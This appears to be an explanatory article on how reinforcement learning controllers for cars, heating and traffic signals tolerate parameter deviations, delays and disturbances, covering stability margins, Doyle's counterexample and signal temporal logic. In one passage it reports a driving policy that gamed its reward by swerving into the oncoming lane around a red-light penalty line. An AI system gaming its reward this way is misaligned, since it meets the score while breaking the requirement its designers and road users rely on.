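# Robustness of reinforcement learning controllers to parameter deviations and disturbances in cyber-physical systems

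## What is a reinforcement learning controller, and what can differ once it is deployed?

A reinforcement learning controller is a program that runs a physical process using a rule learned by trial and error, rather than one written by an engineer as in a conventional controller. The process may be a car on a road, the heating of a house or the traffic at a junction. This physical process is called the plant, and together with the computers that sense and control it, it forms a cyber-physical system. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes learned controllers as increasingly used in vehicles, connected devices and smart cities. The trial and error mostly happens in a simulator, which never exactly matches the real plant. Robustness, in this field, is the degree to which the controller still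 does its job despite the mismatch.

### The feedback loop

In a control loop, sensors measure the plant, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as motors and valves carry it out. The plant responds, and the sensors measure it again.

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026), the controller runs a heat pump that supplies underfloor heating to a simulated 192-square-metre house in Brussels. Every 15 minutes it receives the indoor temperature and the weather forecast and sets the compressor's power between off and full. The driving policies that Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* run on a faster loop, in a simulator that advances 0.1 seconds per step, and output a steering angle and an acceleration.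 A traffic-signal controller at a junction chooses the next signal phase, meaning which streams of traffic get a green light.

Most such loops already have a conventional controller. In buildings it is usually a PID controller, which computes its command from the current error, the error accumulated so far and the error's rate of change. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learned controller can retune the PID controller, replace it, or only choose its target temperature. This choice affects robustness. If the learned controller only picks the target temperature, the PID controller can still compensate for a sticky valve, but if it drives the valve directly, at most a set of hard limits constrains its commands.

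### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning describes the loop as a Markov decision process, which has a handful of parts. The *state* s is a set of numbers describing the plant at one moment, complete enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the next moment. The *action* a is the command. The *transition function* T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the plant moves to state s′ after action a in state s; all the physics lives here. The *reward* r is a number that scores each step. The *policy* π maps what the controller observes to the action it takes, and so the policy is the controller. Training adjusts π to make the expected total of future rewards as large as possible:

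J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The learning algorithm only has to try actions and record what follows, so it needs no formula for T.

In current work the policy is usually a neural network, which can be small. For the Brussels house, Liebeskind and colleagues use two hidden layers of 256 units, with 27 inputs and one output. The inputs include the distance to the upper and lower comfort limits, the time of day, the previous command and forecasts up to twelve hours ahead. They do not include the temperature of the floor or the walls, although both store heat and affect how the room temperature changes. Sensors seldom measure the full state, so a policy normally works from observations that capture only part of it.

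### Why training happens in a simulator

Sisask and colleagues note that learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. One of their policies went through the equivalent of 630 years of driving in eight to ten days of computing. GigaFlow, an earlier driving system that theirs imitates, accumulated 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). Training in real buildings is less dangerous but slow, since collecting a winter's data takes a whole winter, and the occupants would have to live through the experiments. A review by Wang and Hong, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite, found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning in building control had tested it in a real building.

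A simulator needs a value for every quantity it models, such as the car's mass, the grip of its tyres or the lag between command and response. These assumed values are called the nominal parameters. Zhang and colleagues write δ₀ for them and δ for a deviation from them. Their running example is CarRun, a small simulated four-wheeled car that must drive down an avenue between two boundaries. It has two adjustable parameters, one that multiplies the effect of every steering command and one that multiplies the effect of every speed command. In the simplest form of training, both stay at their nominal values throughout.

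Learning usually stops once engineers deploy the policy on the real system. The network's weights stay fixed, as do the list of inputs, the range of commands and the interval between decisions. The policy still reacts to new measurements at every step, and this feedback corrects many errors. If the room is colder than expected, the policy receives a lower temperature reading and heats more. But the rule that maps measurements to commands no longer changes. Suppose a policy has learned to start the heat pump two hours before the family wakes because the simulated floor took two hours to warm. In a house whose floor takes four hours, it will start the pump too late every morning.

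All this is usually called the sim-to-real gap, a term that covers two different things. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) separates them. The *reality gap* is the difference between the two environments, in how the plant moves and in what the sensors report. The *performance gap* is the difference between a particular policy's expected total reward in simulation and in reality, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy doesn't depend on whatever differs, so the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines the performance difference for any measure of performance and without the absolute value. Keeping the sign seems more useful for robustness, because a policy that does better in reality than in simulation is not a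 problem.

### Where a difference enters the loop

"The real world is different" is too vague to test. A better scheme comes from Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, who built a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks for testing learned controllers. They take the Markov decision process and insert *disruptors* at fixed places in the loop, and they call the result a Disrupted-MDP. One step of it runs as follows. The plant is in state s. An observation disruptor D_s changes this to D_s(s), which is what the policy receives. The policy picks an action a. An action disruptor D_a changes it to D_a(a), which is what the plant receives. The plant then moves according to a transition function P that may differ from the nominal P⁰:

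a ~ π( · | D_s(s) ),  s′ ~ P( · | s, D_a(a) )

If both disruptors do nothing and P equals P⁰, the loop is the same as in training. Gu and colleagues also allow for a disruptor on the reward signal, which matters only while learning continues, because a frozen policy no longer uses the reward.

**Observation.** In this case the plant behaves as expected, but the controller's information is wrong. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for traffic signals, adds random noise to the vehicle counts, switches off individual lane detectors for a whole run, or shortens the stretch of road that the detectors cover to as little as ten metres before the stop line. A dead detector is a worse problem than noise because it may give the same reading as an empty lane. In a car, the error may come from a drifting motion sensor or a satellite position distorted by reflections from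 buildings. In the Brussels house, the policy takes the outdoor temperature predicted for the next twelve hours as an input, so a wrong forecast has the same effect as a faulty thermometer. Aljalbout and colleagues add that real sensor noise tends to be correlated over time and to depend on temperature, light and motion, while many simulators draw it independently at each step from a normal distribution of fixed width.

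Even when the policy issues the right command, its effect on the plant can differ from what was intended. An electric vehicle with a weakened battery has less torque available, so a demand for full acceleration produces less than it did in the simulator. A heating valve may pass a different amount of heat for the same opening, depending on operating conditions. Commands can also be delayed. Real traffic signal controllers often run a countdown before a requested phase takes effect, and Al Rafi and colleagues model countdowns of 20 to 60 seconds for a policy that decides every ten seconds. With a 60-second countdown, the policy makes six decisions before the first takes effect. American signal programs also forbid many switches between phases, and in the benchmark a forbidden request has no effect and the current phase continues.

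**Dynamics and outside disturbance.** Both of these change how the plant moves, and Gu and colleagues assign both to a single environment disruptor. They differ in kind all the same, and the simplest thermal model of a room, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give, makes the difference visible:

C · dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q_heating + Q_people + Q_sun

T is the room temperature, C is the room's capacity to store heat, and R is the resistance of its walls to heat loss. C and R are parameters of the plant. If the builders fitted thinner insulation than the drawings show, R is below its nominal value all year. The outdoor temperature T_out, the heat from people and the sunshine are disturbances. They come from outside the plant, vary by the hour, and affect the room temperature even when C and R match their nominal values.

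In a car, likewise, mass and tyre grip are parameters and a crosswind is a disturbance. Sisask and colleagues' simulator caps a vehicle's acceleration at μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration, so a car that enters a bend too fast for its μ runs wider than the policy commanded. At a junction, the way drivers follow one another is part of the dynamics, and Al Rafi and colleagues alter it to imitate rain, snow and heavily loaded vehicles while holding traffic demand fixed. A surge of cars after a football match would be a disturbance.

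The line between parameter deviations and disturbances is not always clear, and how a quantity behaves over time matters more than which of the two it is called. Gu and colleagues list friction with wind as an external change, whereas Zhang and colleagues list it with mass as a physical parameter. Zhang and colleagues also let δ represent almost anything a number can describe, including a sensor error or a steady wind.

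### Constant or changing, random or worst-case

Four passengers add mass to a car for the whole trip, while gusts of wind come and go during it. Wear and battery ageing change slowly, so one can usually treat them as constant over a single run.

Theorists make this contrast precise using *robust* Markov decision processes, in which the transition function is unknown but lies in a given set. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Garud Iyengar's 2005 definitions of two models. In the *static* model, the unknown transition is the same every time the plant returns to a given state and action. In the *dynamic* model, it may change on each return. The dynamic model allows more ways for the environment to reduce the reward, so a policy's guaranteed total reward is never higher than in the static model. A guarantee against changing disturbances therefore also covers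 constant deviations from the same set, though it is somewhat pessimistic for them.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, reports that the two models give the same best guaranteed reward when the uncertainty is *(s, a)-rectangular*, meaning that the error at one state and action places no limit on the error at any other. Errors in physical parameters rarely meet this condition. A wrong value for a car's mass shifts every transition together, so allowing each transition to err independently includes combinations of errors that no real car could have.

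The differences can also be modelled as either random or worst-case, within the same limits. In a random model they follow a probability distribution; Gu and colleagues offer Gaussian and uniform noise as defaults. In a worst-case model an imagined opponent chooses the most harmful differences, which is useful even if no real attacker exists. For example, if gusts are limited to ten metres per second, engineers can draw them at random to estimate how often the car leaves its lane. They can also let an opponent choose the gusts, perhaps saving the strongest for the sharpest bend, to test whether any permitted sequence can push the car out. A car that survives the worst-case test also survives the random one, but a car that survives a thousand random drives may still fail the worst-case test, because those drives may never include the bad combination.

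Gu and colleagues distinguish tests in which the disruptor was active during training from *post-training* tests, in which it appears only afterwards. Post-training tests match the plain case above, in which a frozen policy was trained only on nominal parameters.

### Reward and requirement

So far "doing its job" has meant collecting reward, but the system's owner usually wants it to meet a requirement, a condition that the system's behaviour must satisfy. Even without any deviation, a controller can collect high reward and still violate the requirement.

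Sisask and colleagues wanted cars to stop at red lights. Their simulator draws each light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and subtracts reward whenever a car crosses the line on red. Because the line does not extend across the oncoming lane, the reward only partly captured the requirement not to enter on red. In some test drives, the policy swung into the oncoming lane, went around the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty.

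A better-placed boundary would fix that case, but some requirements are hard to express as a reward. CarRun requires the car's sideways position and speed to stay below fixed limits at every moment. Zhang and colleagues also mention a vehicle that must stop within the next three seconds. Their reward scores one state at a time, and a single state shows the car's speed but not when the three seconds began. At junctions, part of the objective may be missing from the simulator. Al Rafi and colleagues note that traffic agencies weigh delay against emissions, safety and fairness, but simulators expose only some of these terms.

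Losing performance and violating a requirement are therefore separate events. In the Brussels house, the reward at each step is minus the energy term, minus a weight w times the number of degrees by which the room is outside its comfort limits. Two weeks contain 1,344 quarter-hour steps. If the energy term is near one per step, the scale that Liebeskind and colleagues aim for, the energy terms add up to roughly 1,300. If the room is one degree too cold for a single step, the penalty is w, which ranges from 0.02 to 2 in their main comparison. This barely changes the total reward, but it violates a requirement that the room stay within its limits. In a hard frost, energy use climbs steeply and lowers the reward, even though the room stays comfortable throughout.

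A violation is not always the controller's fault. The Brussels house has no cooling, and some of its simulated runs begin with the room already outside the limits, so no controller could satisfy the requirement at every step.

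## Why can a small deviation break a requirement?

A controller can be optimal for its simulator and still violate a requirement when the real system differs slightly from that simulator. This problem comes more from feedback itself than from neural networks, and even a plant described by a single number can show it.

### A car in a crosswind

The following is an illustration, not a model of a real vehicle. Let x be a car's sideways distance from the middle of its lane, in metres. At each step the controller issues a steering correction u, and the car moves according to

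x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + d

Here b is the steering strength and d is a steady sideways push, such as wind. Their nominal values are b = 1 and d = 0. The policy is u = −k·x, which steers back in proportion to the error, so training only has to find the gain k. The reward at each step is −x², and the requirement is |x| ≤ 1.

In the simulator the rule reduces to x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t). With k = 1 the car returns to the middle after one step and stays there, and no policy can do better. For any gain k between 0 and 2, the squared errors over a long run add up to x(0)²/(k(2 − k)), which is smallest at k = 1 and a third larger at k = 0.5. A learning algorithm that works correctly will therefore settle on k = 1.

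Now suppose that the real steering responds one step late. The car then reacts to where it was, not to where it is:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Solutions of this equation are built from terms of the form zᵗ, where z is a root of z² − z + k = 0. The magnitude of z is the factor by which the error grows or shrinks per step. For any k above 0.25, the two roots are complex numbers of magnitude √k. At k = 1, the magnitude is exactly 1 and the angle is 60 degrees, so the car swings from side to side without settling and repeats the same pattern every six steps. If it starts 0.8 metres off centre, its positions in metres are 0.8, 0.8, 0, −0.8, −0.8 and 0. At k = 0.5, the magnitude is 0.71, and the same car stays within 0.1 metres of the middle from the sixth step on.

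The weaving car has not yet violated the requirement. If the steering is 5% stronger (b = 1.05), each swing is a little wider than the last, and on the ninth step the car is 1.06 metres from the middle. Without the delay, the same 5% hardly matters, because the error still shrinks by a factor of twenty at every step.

A low gain leaves the car further off centre in wind. The car comes to rest where the steering exactly cancels the push, at x = d/(b·k). With k = 0.5, it rests at 0.80 metres when b = 1 and d = 0.4, and at 0.86 metres when the steering is weaker (b = 0.7) but the push is gentler (d = 0.3). Both are within the limit. With the weaker steering and the stronger push together, the resting point is 1.14 metres, and a car that starts in the middle crosses the limit on the fifth step. With k = 1, it would come to rest at 0.57 metres.

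| Gain k | Total nominal cost, as a multiple of x(0)² | Factor per step with one step of delay | Resting error with b = 0.7, d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 1.14 (fails) |
| 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 (never settles) | 0.57 |
| 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.14 (diverges) | 0.44 |

The policies in the rows for 0.7 and 1.3 have the same nominal cost, but with one step of delay, one settles and the other swings off the road. Reward in the nominal simulator therefore doesn't measure how well a policy tolerates deviations.

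Deviations can also break a requirement in combination when each is harmless alone. With a gain of 0.7, the car meets the requirement under the delay, and also under weak steering with the strong push. With all three, it overshoots its resting point and reaches 1.004 metres on the third step, a failure that testing one deviation at a time would miss.

Protecting against one deviation can also weaken protection against another. Lowering the gain k lets the car tolerate more delay but makes it more vulnerable to wind. The usual way to lower k is to penalize control effort in the reward. With a reward of −x² − 2u², the best gain becomes exactly 0.5. The weight of 2 therefore helps determine which deviations the car will survive, even if the designer chose it only to reduce wear on the steering. Adding a term for accumulated error, as in a PID controller, would remove the resting error in a steady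 wind, but the term reacts to old errors and so usually reduces the delay the car can tolerate.

### Gain margin and delay margin

Control engineers measure this kind of room with gain and delay margins. The *gain margin* is how far a factor κ that multiplies every command can move from 1 before the loop becomes unstable. It has an upper limit above 1 and a lower limit below 1. The *delay margin* is the longest delay between measurement and command at which the loop remains stable. In the example, with k = 1, the upper gain margin is 2 and the car cannot tolerate one step of delay. With k = 0.5, the upper gain margin is 4 and the car can tolerate two steps of delay but not three. One step of delay halves the upper gain margin, to 1 for k = 1 and to 2 for k = 0.5.

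For a linear plant with a known model, these numbers follow from a formula. Such a formula rarely exists for a neural network controlling a nonlinear plant, so the engineer has to experiment. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, describe a procedure that needs no model. The engineer starts the plant near the state it should hold, runs the policy with a delay of d steps inserted, waits for the initial movement to die down, and checks whether the plant stays inside a small box around the target. If the plant stays inside, the engineer tries a longer delay, and otherwise a shorter one. Because more delay pushes a stable loop towards instability, a binary search over m candidate delays takes about log₂ m rounds. The test for gain works the same way.

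The result is an estimate without a formal guarantee. A run of a few seconds can miss a slow drift, and when Turchetta and colleagues ran longer simulations, they discarded some controllers that had looked stable. The experimenter must also be able to bring the plant to the edge of instability many times without breaking it, which usually means using a simulator. *State-Compensation-Linearization-Based Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) offers a more theoretical method for nonlinear plants. The method splits off a linear part and measures its margin.

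A stable controller can also violate the requirement. The gain k = 0.5 has the best margins of the gains in the table, yet it is the only one that fails in the wind. Turchetta and colleagues note that their procedure works for any test with a pass or fail outcome, so an engineer can replace "stays stable" with "stays in lane" and run the same search.

Their own experiment used a Furuta pendulum, in which the controller has to balance a rod upright on a hinge at the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller was a weighted sum of four measurements, so training only had to find four weights. One search optimized reward alone in simulation, and the others optimized reward together with either the delay margin or the lower gain margin. Each search produced five controllers, and each ran five times on the real pendulum in each of four conditions. A run failed if the rod leaned more than 20 degrees.

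| Trained in simulation for | Failures, unmodified pendulum | Failures with 2 grams added |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 80% | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 84% |
| Reward and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% |

The controllers trained only for reward usually let the pendulum fall within about a second. Ordinary differences between a textbook model and a laboratory device were enough to cause this, even with the unaltered pendulum in the first column. The delay-margin controllers did far better on the unaltered pendulum but offered little protection against two extra grams. Turchetta and colleagues suspect that the gain margin worked better partly because estimates of it are less noisy.

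When the researchers trained directly on the hardware, the difference was smaller. They had only one controller per method, and both survived an extra 5 grams. With an extra 9 grams, the reward-only controller failed all five runs and the gain-margin controller failed none. With 5 grams plus noise on the motor and sensors, neither failed, and the reward-only controller had the better average reward, −0.259 against −0.366. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that the robust controller did better throughout. This early work, on a small device with a linear controller, shows that searching for reward alone can produce a fragile controller. It provides little evidence about how often this happens with neural networks.

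In *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019) trained a neural-network autopilot for a simulated tail-steered aircraft flying at two to four times the speed of sound. The network reads the angle of attack, speed and height, and sets the four gains of a conventional autopilot, which commands the fin. To measure the system's stability margins, they multiplied the fin command by an increasing factor until the aircraft became unstable, then repeated the test by delaying the command by increasing amounts.

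Aerospace engineers express the tolerated delay as a *phase margin*, a fraction of one cycle of the oscillation that occurs at the edge of instability. If that oscillation has frequency f and the loop tolerates a delay Δt, the phase margin is 360·f·Δt degrees. At two cycles per second, 45 degrees would be about 63 milliseconds. At the three heights that Shin and colleagues report, the autopilot had a phase margin of more than 45 degrees and could tolerate its commands being doubled (6 decibels), which are common design minimums. They also randomly changed the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 40% either way, although the network's training had not included such changes. The aircraft responded differently at first but eventually followed its commands just as accurately.

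So a policy trained only on nominal parameters isn't necessarily fragile. It's unclear how much of the robustness comes from the learning, since engineers have refined the design of the fixed autopilot around the network over decades. None of this has been tested in flight.

In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) recall that some systems have large gain and phase margins when each is measured separately, yet become unstable under an arbitrarily small simultaneous change in gain and phase. They therefore use the *disk margin*, which covers simultaneous changes, and train networks to respect it.

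### Doyle's counterexample

The conflict between optimality and tolerance long predates learned controllers. In the 1970s, control theorists could already compute optimal controllers for linear plants with a quadratic cost, like x² in the example. If sensors measure the full state, the result is the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), which has excellent stability margins. *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* (Postlethwaite, 2000) gives these margins as an unlimited increase in gain, a gain reduction of at least half and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

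He adds that controllers acting at fixed intervals approach these figures only as the intervals get shorter. The example car's k = 1, for instance, is an LQR solution, but its upper gain margin is only 2 because a whole step passes between corrections.

Sensors seldom measure the full state, however. The *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller therefore adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy partial measurements, and acts on the estimate as if it were exact. This is also optimal under the controller's assumptions, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

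His proof is a plant with two state variables and one sensor. Let q be the weight on state errors in the cost and σ the strength of the random noise driving the plant. If the real plant responds to commands m times as strongly as the model, stability requires

m < 1 + 1/(f·g), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and g = 2 + √(4 + σ)

With q = σ = 1, the bound is about 1.056, so commands that act 6% too strongly make the optimal loop unstable. As q or σ grows, so does f or g, and the bound approaches 1. The filter contains a copy of the nominal model, including the nominal strength of the commands. When the real strength differs, the filter mispredicts the effect of every command, and the controller responds to an error that its own commands partly cause.

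An LQG controller can tolerate large changes in gain, although LQG design does not guarantee it. *doyle counterexample*, an undated sheet of calculations on the same plant, includes an LQG design, based on different noise assumptions, that tolerates gains from 0.47 to 167. It also includes a simple PID controller that tolerates any increase in gain. But the PID controller has a shorter delay margin, 0.077 time units compared with 0.132 for Doyle's fragile design with q = σ = 1, because it acts much faster and the same delay takes up more of a cycle.

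Reinforcement learning on partial observations includes Doyle's problem as a special case, so a successful learner should have the same fragility. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested this in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They ran a simple policy search on a version of Doyle's plant with 0.1-second time steps. The search started from 30,000 random settings of four policy parameters and adjusted each setting to increase the reward, which they computed exactly rather than estimating it from simulated runs as an ordinary learner would. The best policy came within 8.3% of the optimal cost, but it became unstable if commands acted 1.1% too strongly or 3.7% too weakly, and its phase margin was a third of a degree.

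On this plant, a noisier simulator makes the policy less robust, because the margins of the optimal controller shrink as the noise driving the plant increases. Such noise is only a disturbance, whereas a wrong gain is inside the feedback loop and distorts every command, including those meant to correct earlier distortions. Venkataraman and Seiler recovered the margins by randomly varying the gain during training, though this lowered the reward somewhat.

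### What learning adds

Beyond this inherited conflict, researchers give several reasons why learned policies in particular might be brittle. The evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported explanation is that training fits the policy to one set of dynamics. The pendulum results are direct evidence of this on real hardware. Venkataraman and Seiler add evidence from a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, on which they repeated the policy search 25 times. All 25 policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the optimum of 0.0072. Yet the simultaneous gain and phase changes they could tolerate differed widely, with disk margins from 1.013 to 1.31, or gain changes of roughly 1% to 31%. The training objective did not reward larger margins, so how robust each policy turned out to be was largely luck.

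The missing dynamics can matter even when they are very fast. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues, 2026) considers a motor whose current takes a moment to build up after the voltage changes. Engineers often leave this lag out of their models because it is short, and a policy that does not observe the current acts as if there were no lag. But the lag acts much like a small delay, and the paper concludes that learning without an explicit model is more sensitive to it than one would expect. Keeping the loop stable requires a distinctly less aggressive controller. The paper argues for a rival, model-based method, but the mechanism is the same as in the example car.

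A policy may also meet states that it never visited in training. Under nominal conditions, the car with k = 1 spends every step after the first at exactly x = 0, but in the wind it sits at 0.4. The linear rule u = −k·x works equally well there, but a neural network that wasn't trained in that region may choose a poor action, which can lead to a state still further from the training data. Trainers therefore usually start runs from many different states, as Shin and colleagues did across the aircraft's whole range of speeds and heights.

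Direct evidence for this explanation is weaker. Shin and colleagues also trained a network to move the fin itself, without the conventional autopilot, and found that it could not follow commands unlike those in training. The network that set autopilot gains could, although it too had been trained on only one size of command. This fits the explanation, but the fin-control network may just have been a worse policy, since it had learned slowly even on a single fixed flight condition. The study shows that unfamiliar states cause trouble in one simulated aircraft, but it is a conjecture that they explain most failures after a change of parameters.

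The simulator can also be inaccurate in places that matter to the policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must cross a wall through one small gap where the wind is complicated. A simulator learned from random movements was inaccurate in the gap, and further rounds of training focused there fixed the problem. A simulator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy trained in it will work.

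Optimisation makes such errors worse, because it seeks out whatever scores well, including things that score well only by mistake. The Tartu driving policy that went around the end of the red-light line is a plain case, though there the flaw lay in how the simulator drew the rule and not in its physics. For errors in physical parameters there is a proof. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the true parameters come from some probability distribution and that training uses n samples from it. Write J(θ) for the expected reward of a policy with weights θ over the whole distribution, and Ĵₙ(θ) for its average reward on the n samples. The *simulation optimisation bias* is

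E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

On average, the best score in simulation is at least as high as the best score anyone could achieve over the whole distribution. This holds even when the parameter errors are unbiased. Picking the highest of several uncertain values favours overestimates, which is also why an auction winner can overpay.

In the car example, suppose half of all cars have b = 0.7 and half have b = 1.3, and a designer builds the simulator from one car picked at random. Training tunes k to that car and reaches the lowest possible cost, x(0)², whichever car was picked. Across both kinds of car, no single gain achieves an average cost below about 1.09·x(0)². A gain tuned to the weak steering (b = 0.7) has a cost of 3.8·x(0)² in a car with the strong steering (b = 1.3), because it overshoots by a wide margin.

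The optimism is proved, and it shrinks as n grows, but the proof assumes that reality is drawn from the same distribution as the simulators. It does not cover simulators that omit a physical effect, where exploitation could be worst. Muratore and colleagues warn that policies which exploit a flawed physics model can damage a robot, but the inequality does not measure how often that happens.

Jerky, high-gain action, meaning large commands that change abruptly from one step to the next, may also make a controller fragile. The effect of high gain is well established. In the example car, more gain leaves less room for delay. In Doyle's plant, a larger penalty on state errors relative to effort shrinks the margins towards zero, and Venkataraman and Seiler note that the same change in the reward also shrinks a learned policy's margins. Abrupt commands should reduce robustness further, because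 a real actuator that cannot follow them lags behind, and the lag acts like a delay.

It is less clear whether learned policies are jerkier than others. Shin and colleagues penalized fast fin movement in the reward, and their autopilot moved the fin less than the conventional one they compared it with. This suggests that jerkiness comes from a reward that doesn't penalize control effort, and a conventional design can also lack such a penalty.

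The remaining explanation is that good policies operate close to a constraint. When every extra degree of heating uses electricity, a policy can meet a comfort limit with the least electricity by holding the room exactly at the limit. If the floor then warms slightly more slowly than in the simulator, the room becomes too cold. This reasoning holds for any reward that keeps improving up to the limit, and it applies equally to conventional optimisation.

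Measurements that isolate this cause are harder to find. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying the reliability of trained policies, reports a suggestive result from a simulated driving task called SafetyCar. In 10,000 episodes with no delay, a policy trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, never failed the driving task but exceeded its safety budget in 19.5% of episodes, while the test allowed 5%. That policy had no margin left for a deviation. But we can't tell from this rate whether the policy was driving skilfully at the edge of the budget or had never learned to keep away from it, so this cause remains a reasonable conjecture.

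## How is a controller's tolerance to deviations defined and measured?

Researchers measure robustness in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two controllers counts as more robust. Some measures use the reward from training. Others use a requirement the system must meet, which researchers must first state precisely.

### Average return, worst-case return and violation rate

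The usual test changes the simulator's parameters and records the trained policy's *return*, its total reward over a run. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) gives the recipe. The tester picks K parameter values, runs the policy 30 times at each, and averages those 30 returns to get R₁, …, R_K. Two numbers summarise them:

R_average = (R₁ + … + R_K)/K,  R_worst = the smallest of R₁, …, R_K

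In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) computed both kinds of score for five simulated legged robots, varying three parameters for each, such as ground friction and torso mass, over a regular grid. They trained one policy on nominal parameters only, another with domain randomization, which draws new simulator parameters at random for each run, and two more, M2TD3 and RARL, against a simulated opponent optimized to lower the reward. They rescaled the scores so that the nominal policy gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

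| Training | Average return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal parameters only | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 |

Domain randomization scores highest on average, while M2TD3 scores highest in the worst case. RARL scores lower on average than training without a robustness method, but higher in the worst case. The worst-case ranking is uncertain because the top two methods' scores varied across repeated training runs by about as much as the scores themselves.

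An average can hide complete failure at a few parameter values if the policy does well at the rest. The worst-case return, R_worst, depends on a single point of the grid, often an extreme one. It is the lowest of several averages, so one disastrous run in 30 may barely change it. Both the average and R_worst also depend on the range the tester chose. One of the robots has a nominal torso mass of 6.36 and a tested range from 0.1 to 7, so its scores mostly reflect performance on much lighter robots.

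The *violation rate* is the share of runs that break the system's requirement, which neither of the previous two numbers measures. But it counts a car that strays a centimetre over the line the same as one that leaves the road. It also combines two kinds of chance, so a rate of 2% could mean either that every car fails occasionally or that one car in fifty always fails.

### Signal temporal logic

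To count violations, we need a requirement that a computer can check. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing such requirements. Its formulas describe a *signal*, a record of measured quantities over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces STL to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic.

The simplest formula is a *predicate*, such as |y| < 1, which compares a quantity with a threshold. The operators "not", "and" and "or" build larger formulas from predicates, and temporal operators specify when a formula must hold. For a given signal, every formula is either true or false and also has a numerical value, the STL robustness value ρ.

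| Formula | True when | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate μ > 0 | μ is positive now | μ |
| Not φ | φ is false | The value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | Both are true | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | At least one is true | The larger of the two values |
| Always φ, from time a to b | φ is true at every moment in the window | The lowest value of φ in the window |
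| Eventually φ, from time a to b | φ is true at some moment in the window | The highest value of φ in the window |

If a vehicle counts as stopped below 0.1 metres per second, the requirement that it stop within three seconds becomes "eventually v < 0.1, from 0 to 3 seconds". If the speed readings in those three seconds are 4, 2 and 0.05, the margins (0.1 minus each speed) are −3.9, −1.9 and 0.05, and the requirement's value is the largest margin, 0.05.

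The remaining operator is *until*. "φ until ψ" requires ψ to become true at some moment in the window and φ to be true up to then, as in "speed stays below 2 until the car has left the junction". Each moment in the window gets a score, which is the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value up to it. The robustness value is the highest of these scores.

The requirement on CarRun, the small simulated car from the first section, has the form "always (|y| < 1 and |v| < 2)", where y is the sideways position and v the speed. Take limits of 1 metre and 2 metres per second and a drive of three steps:

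| Step | y | v | Position margin | Speed margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

"And" takes the smaller margin at each step, and "always" takes the lowest of these, so the value is 0.1. If the last y were 1.1, the position margin at that step would be −0.1, and so would the value for the whole drive. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) restates the theorem that a signal satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. If the value is zero, the signal may either satisfy or violate the formula.

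The sign of the result is reliable, but its size depends on the units, because the calculation compared 0.1 metres with 0.2 metres per second. With y in centimetres, the position margins are 80, 40 and 10, so the lowest number is now the speed margin of 0.2 at step 2. This gives the same drive a different value and a different worst moment. If each margin is divided by its own limit, position and speed tie at 0.1, since each came within 10% of its limit.

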